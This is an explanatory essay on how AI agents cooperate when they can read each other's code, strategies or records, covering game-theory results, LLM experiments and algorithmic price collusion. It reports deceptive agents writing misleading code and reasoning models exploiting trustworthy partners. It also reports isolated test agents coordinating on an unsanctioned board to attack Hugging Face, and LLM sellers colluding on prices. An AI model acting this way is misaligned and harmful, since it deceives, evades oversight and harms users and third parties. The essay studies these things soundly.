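The ban on AI social scoring took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine offenders up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Regulators first had to interpret its terms. The Dutch data protection authority held a public consultation, which stressed that people should be able to challenge their scores and that independent auditors should check the systems, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social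 scoring prohibition*. The consultation also drew on a 2024 Dutch report on the fight against benefit fraud, which documented how officials' risk profiles had led to discrimination, even though the Netherlands is a democracy with independent courts.

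## How AI agents behave when they can observe one another

A social score gives strangers a rough summary of a person's past conduct, but software can be examined much more closely. Anyone with a program's logs can see what it has done, and anyone with its code can often work out what it would do in new situations. As people hand more of their buying, bargaining and pricing to AI agents, those agents will deal with one another, and each may be able to examine the other first.

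### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. In thousands of units, the outcomes are:

| | Fund B gives to climate | Fund B cleans its town |
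|---|---|---|
| Fund A gives to climate | A 40, B 40 | A 20, B 50 |
| Fund A cleans its town | A 50, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Each fund does better by cleaning its own town, whatever the other fund does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 40. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the funds can't punish each other later because they are spending the last of their money.

Now suppose each fund hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before deciding. Fund A submits a program that gives to climate if the other program is an exact copy and cleans the town otherwise. If Fund B submits the same program, both get 40. If it submits anything else, it gets at most 30, because Fund A's program cleans its own town. Neither fund gains by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called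 this a program equilibrium in 2004.

The condition *p* × *L* > *g* applies here too. A fund that defects unnoticed gets 50, which is 10 more than it would get by cooperating, but being noticed cuts that to 30. Cooperation therefore holds if the chance of being noticed is above one half. Reading the code raises that chance to 1, which makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

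Copy-matching is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but use different variable names would defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld fixes this with a program that simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs would keep simulating each other forever, so each one cooperates 1% of the time without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 steps on average, with a cooperation that every earlier step copies. A fund that always cleans its town would get only 30.2 on average against this program.

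Another repair is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they search long enough for a proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

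### How much the programs must see

Most agents won't have each other's complete code. An agent might be able to send another agent test questions, or might know only which company built it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of partial information with eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, including the proof-searching program. Each program was given only the probability that it was facing each of the eight. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reached a threshold, which represented its level of caution.

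Transparency was measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the information removed, from 0 to 1, and programs that earned more became more common. With caution at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, while every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. With caution at 50%, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about how similar the code was. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

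The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and some outcomes depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question in logic about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if a player can swap its program for one that looks the same but acts differently, the possible outcomes are the same as if nobody could see anything. Testing has this weakness because an agent that passes every test may still behave differently on untested inputs.

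### Sharing secrets on conditions

Some bargains fail because one side knows something it can't safely reveal. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton show how programs that can inspect each other could prevent this.

Suppose two companies are in a dispute over $100,000, and going to court costs each side $10,000. Company B has an 80% chance of winning if its evidence is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Company A thinks the two are equally likely. After court costs, B expects $70,000 from going to court if its evidence is strong and $10,000 if it is weak. If A offers $70,000, B always accepts and A keeps $30,000. If A offers $10,000, B accepts only if its evidence is weak, and A keeps $50,000 on average. So A offers $10,000, and half the time the two go to court and waste a combined $20,000.

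B could show A its evidence, but suppose the documents also contain a trade secret, and B would lose 25 if A used it. After seeing the documents, A could offer B 70 and use the secret anyway, which would leave B with 45. B does better to withhold the documents and sue.

With conditional disclosure, B's program releases the documents only if it verifies that A's program will pay 80 and delete the secret. B then gets 80 instead of 70, and A keeps 20 instead of 10. People find it hard to make this promise because they can't forget a secret on request. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove conditions under which agents that can commit in this way avoid the waste, and show how to write such programs.

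According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), the idea would require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and different agents' ways of committing may be incompatible. A company might well refuse to show a rival how its bargaining agent makes decisions.

### When language models read each other's strategies

An agent that can read and understand another's code doesn't need proofs or exact copies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

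In one experiment, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play against each other. Before each rewrite, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions just to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code designed to mislead whoever read it, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. When higher-scoring types became more common, the prisoner's dilemma could end with a population of honest agents or of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

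The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. After that they relied increasingly on their opponents' past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), strategies are short documents in ordinary English rather than code. Claude Opus 4.6 applies one player's document to the text of the other's to determine whether that player splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs. The best of nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it, and it received a share from eight of the nine, counting itself. A strategy that always shared received a share from five, and one that always kept the money received a share from one.

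One of the more elaborate strategies, much like the stern rule, did not share with anyone who was generous to takers. Another did not share with anyone who would take from a generous player. As a result, the two did not share with each other, although both were meant to protect cooperation.

In both studies, opponents read the text that determines what happens. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can yet read in that way, so today's agents have to rely mostly on one another's records.

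### Four ways to get language models to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared records with other ways of sustaining cooperation. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

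The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column shows this percentage after higher-scoring models had displaced the others.

| Mechanism | How it works | Gain achieved | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same partners play again and see the last three rounds | 59% | 99% |
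| Reputation, basic | Partners change every round, and players see a new partner's recent record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, detailed | As above, plus the records of that partner's earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

All four mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation, but cooperation fell steeply when partners kept changing, even though each player could see its new partner's record. Indirect reciprocity should work better when players know whom someone refused and why, but the detailed records did no better than the basic ones. They may have done worse, though the gap is within the margin of error.

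The models punished bad records much more than they rewarded good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in at least half of its first rounds. Many players therefore had a bad record almost from the start, and retaliation spread as players changed partners.

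Longer records can reduce cooperation. Under the reputation mechanisms, the models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that in one game the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% when it saw one past round to 25% when it saw 80, while Gemma 3 12B stayed at 100% throughout. In another game, Llama 4 Scout swung between almost no cooperation and almost full cooperation as the length of the record changed. All of these models are at least one generation old, and newer ones may handle records better.

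### Do agents behave better when observed?

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether language models act as if they had the human motive of image concern. They ran single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma on five small open-weight models, three trained to reason step by step and two trained only to follow instructions. They told the model in half the rounds that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous. They also gave it the partner's public score, from −5 to +5.

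| | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | +53 points | +37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | +12 points | +4 points |

The 12 points are close to the average effect of visibility on people, which is roughly 14 points in Bradley and colleagues' results. The resemblance may be shallow, because each game lasted one round. The models had nothing to gain later from a good reputation and may have been reproducing how people write about being watched. More worryingly, when the choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score than against those one point lower, which suggests that they were exploiting the most trustworthy partners.

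When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round might not give the best total over a whole game, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents in repeated play widened from 53 to 80 percentage points. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore change how it responds to others at least as much as a public record does.

### A commitment that everyone can see

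Most of the successful programs described so far could defect against a defector. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model an AI that cannot do this and ask how it would affect its users.

Two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Selfish players care only about these earnings. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them. Neither player can see which type the other is.

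Without AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability *q* expects to earn 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so she cooperates only if *q* is above one half. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone defects and earns 1.

Now each person picks an AI to act for them. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained one does whatever its user prefers. Both sides see which AI the other has picked. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates too, while a selfish person defects against it. If conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population, the first of them to adopt the moral AI expects a payoff of 6*x*, compared with 1 from mutual defection, so adopting it is worthwhile when *x* is above one sixth. When *x* is between one sixth and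 one half, the moral AI produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen.

But selfish people earn more from it. Using Ao and Wu's formulas, average earnings are:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 17% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

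The moral AI works only because conditional cooperators respond to it by cooperating. They earn less than the other type while it is in use, and Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40% to one sixth, at which point nobody uses the moral AI any more and everyone defects again.

Greater observability makes the moral AI more valuable as a commitment, keeps it in use for longer and leaves fewer conditional cooperators at the end. If people saw each other's AI only half the time, the moral AI would be worth using only when conditional cooperators were more than a third of the population. Their decline would therefore stop at a third, instead of the sixth reached when every AI choice is visible.

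The result depends on strangers having to deal with each other. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI, one equilibrium is for everyone to adopt the moral AI and earn 3, which prevents exploitation and stops the decline. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. The assumption about selection is also strong, because people don't necessarily lose their taste for fairness when others earn more. An AI that cooperated only with other cooperative AIs, as the copy-matching program does, would not expose its user to exploitation.

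### When agents cooperate at others' expense

The two charitable funds do good by cooperating, but agents can also cooperate against the people who rely on them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which would count as a generous contribution in a public goods game.

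Price collusion is another example. The laboratory markets had more of it when rivals' prices were visible. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that when firms let AI set their prices, the problem is preventing cooperation rather than achieving it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could see the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which prices brought it the most profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The programs had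 learned to punish price cuts, which they could do only because they could see each other's prices.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that pricing programs ended up with much lower prices when they also estimated what they would have earned at other prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models acting as sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long training these programs need. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how far above that level prices rose.

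The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013 they have had to report price changes to the competition authority, which passes them on to apps that help drivers find the cheapest fuel. Rival stations can follow the same data. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, and in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied how profit margins changed. There is no public list of which stations bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster.

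Margins rose by about 9% on average at fuel stations that adopted the pricing software and had local competitors, but did not rise at adopters without competitors. If the software had merely become better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

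Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and two programs that only track and respond to each other's prices may not have made one. Regulators could instead delay the release of price data, so a fuel station that cut its price would win customers before its rival's software reacted. But drivers would also learn later which station was cheapest.
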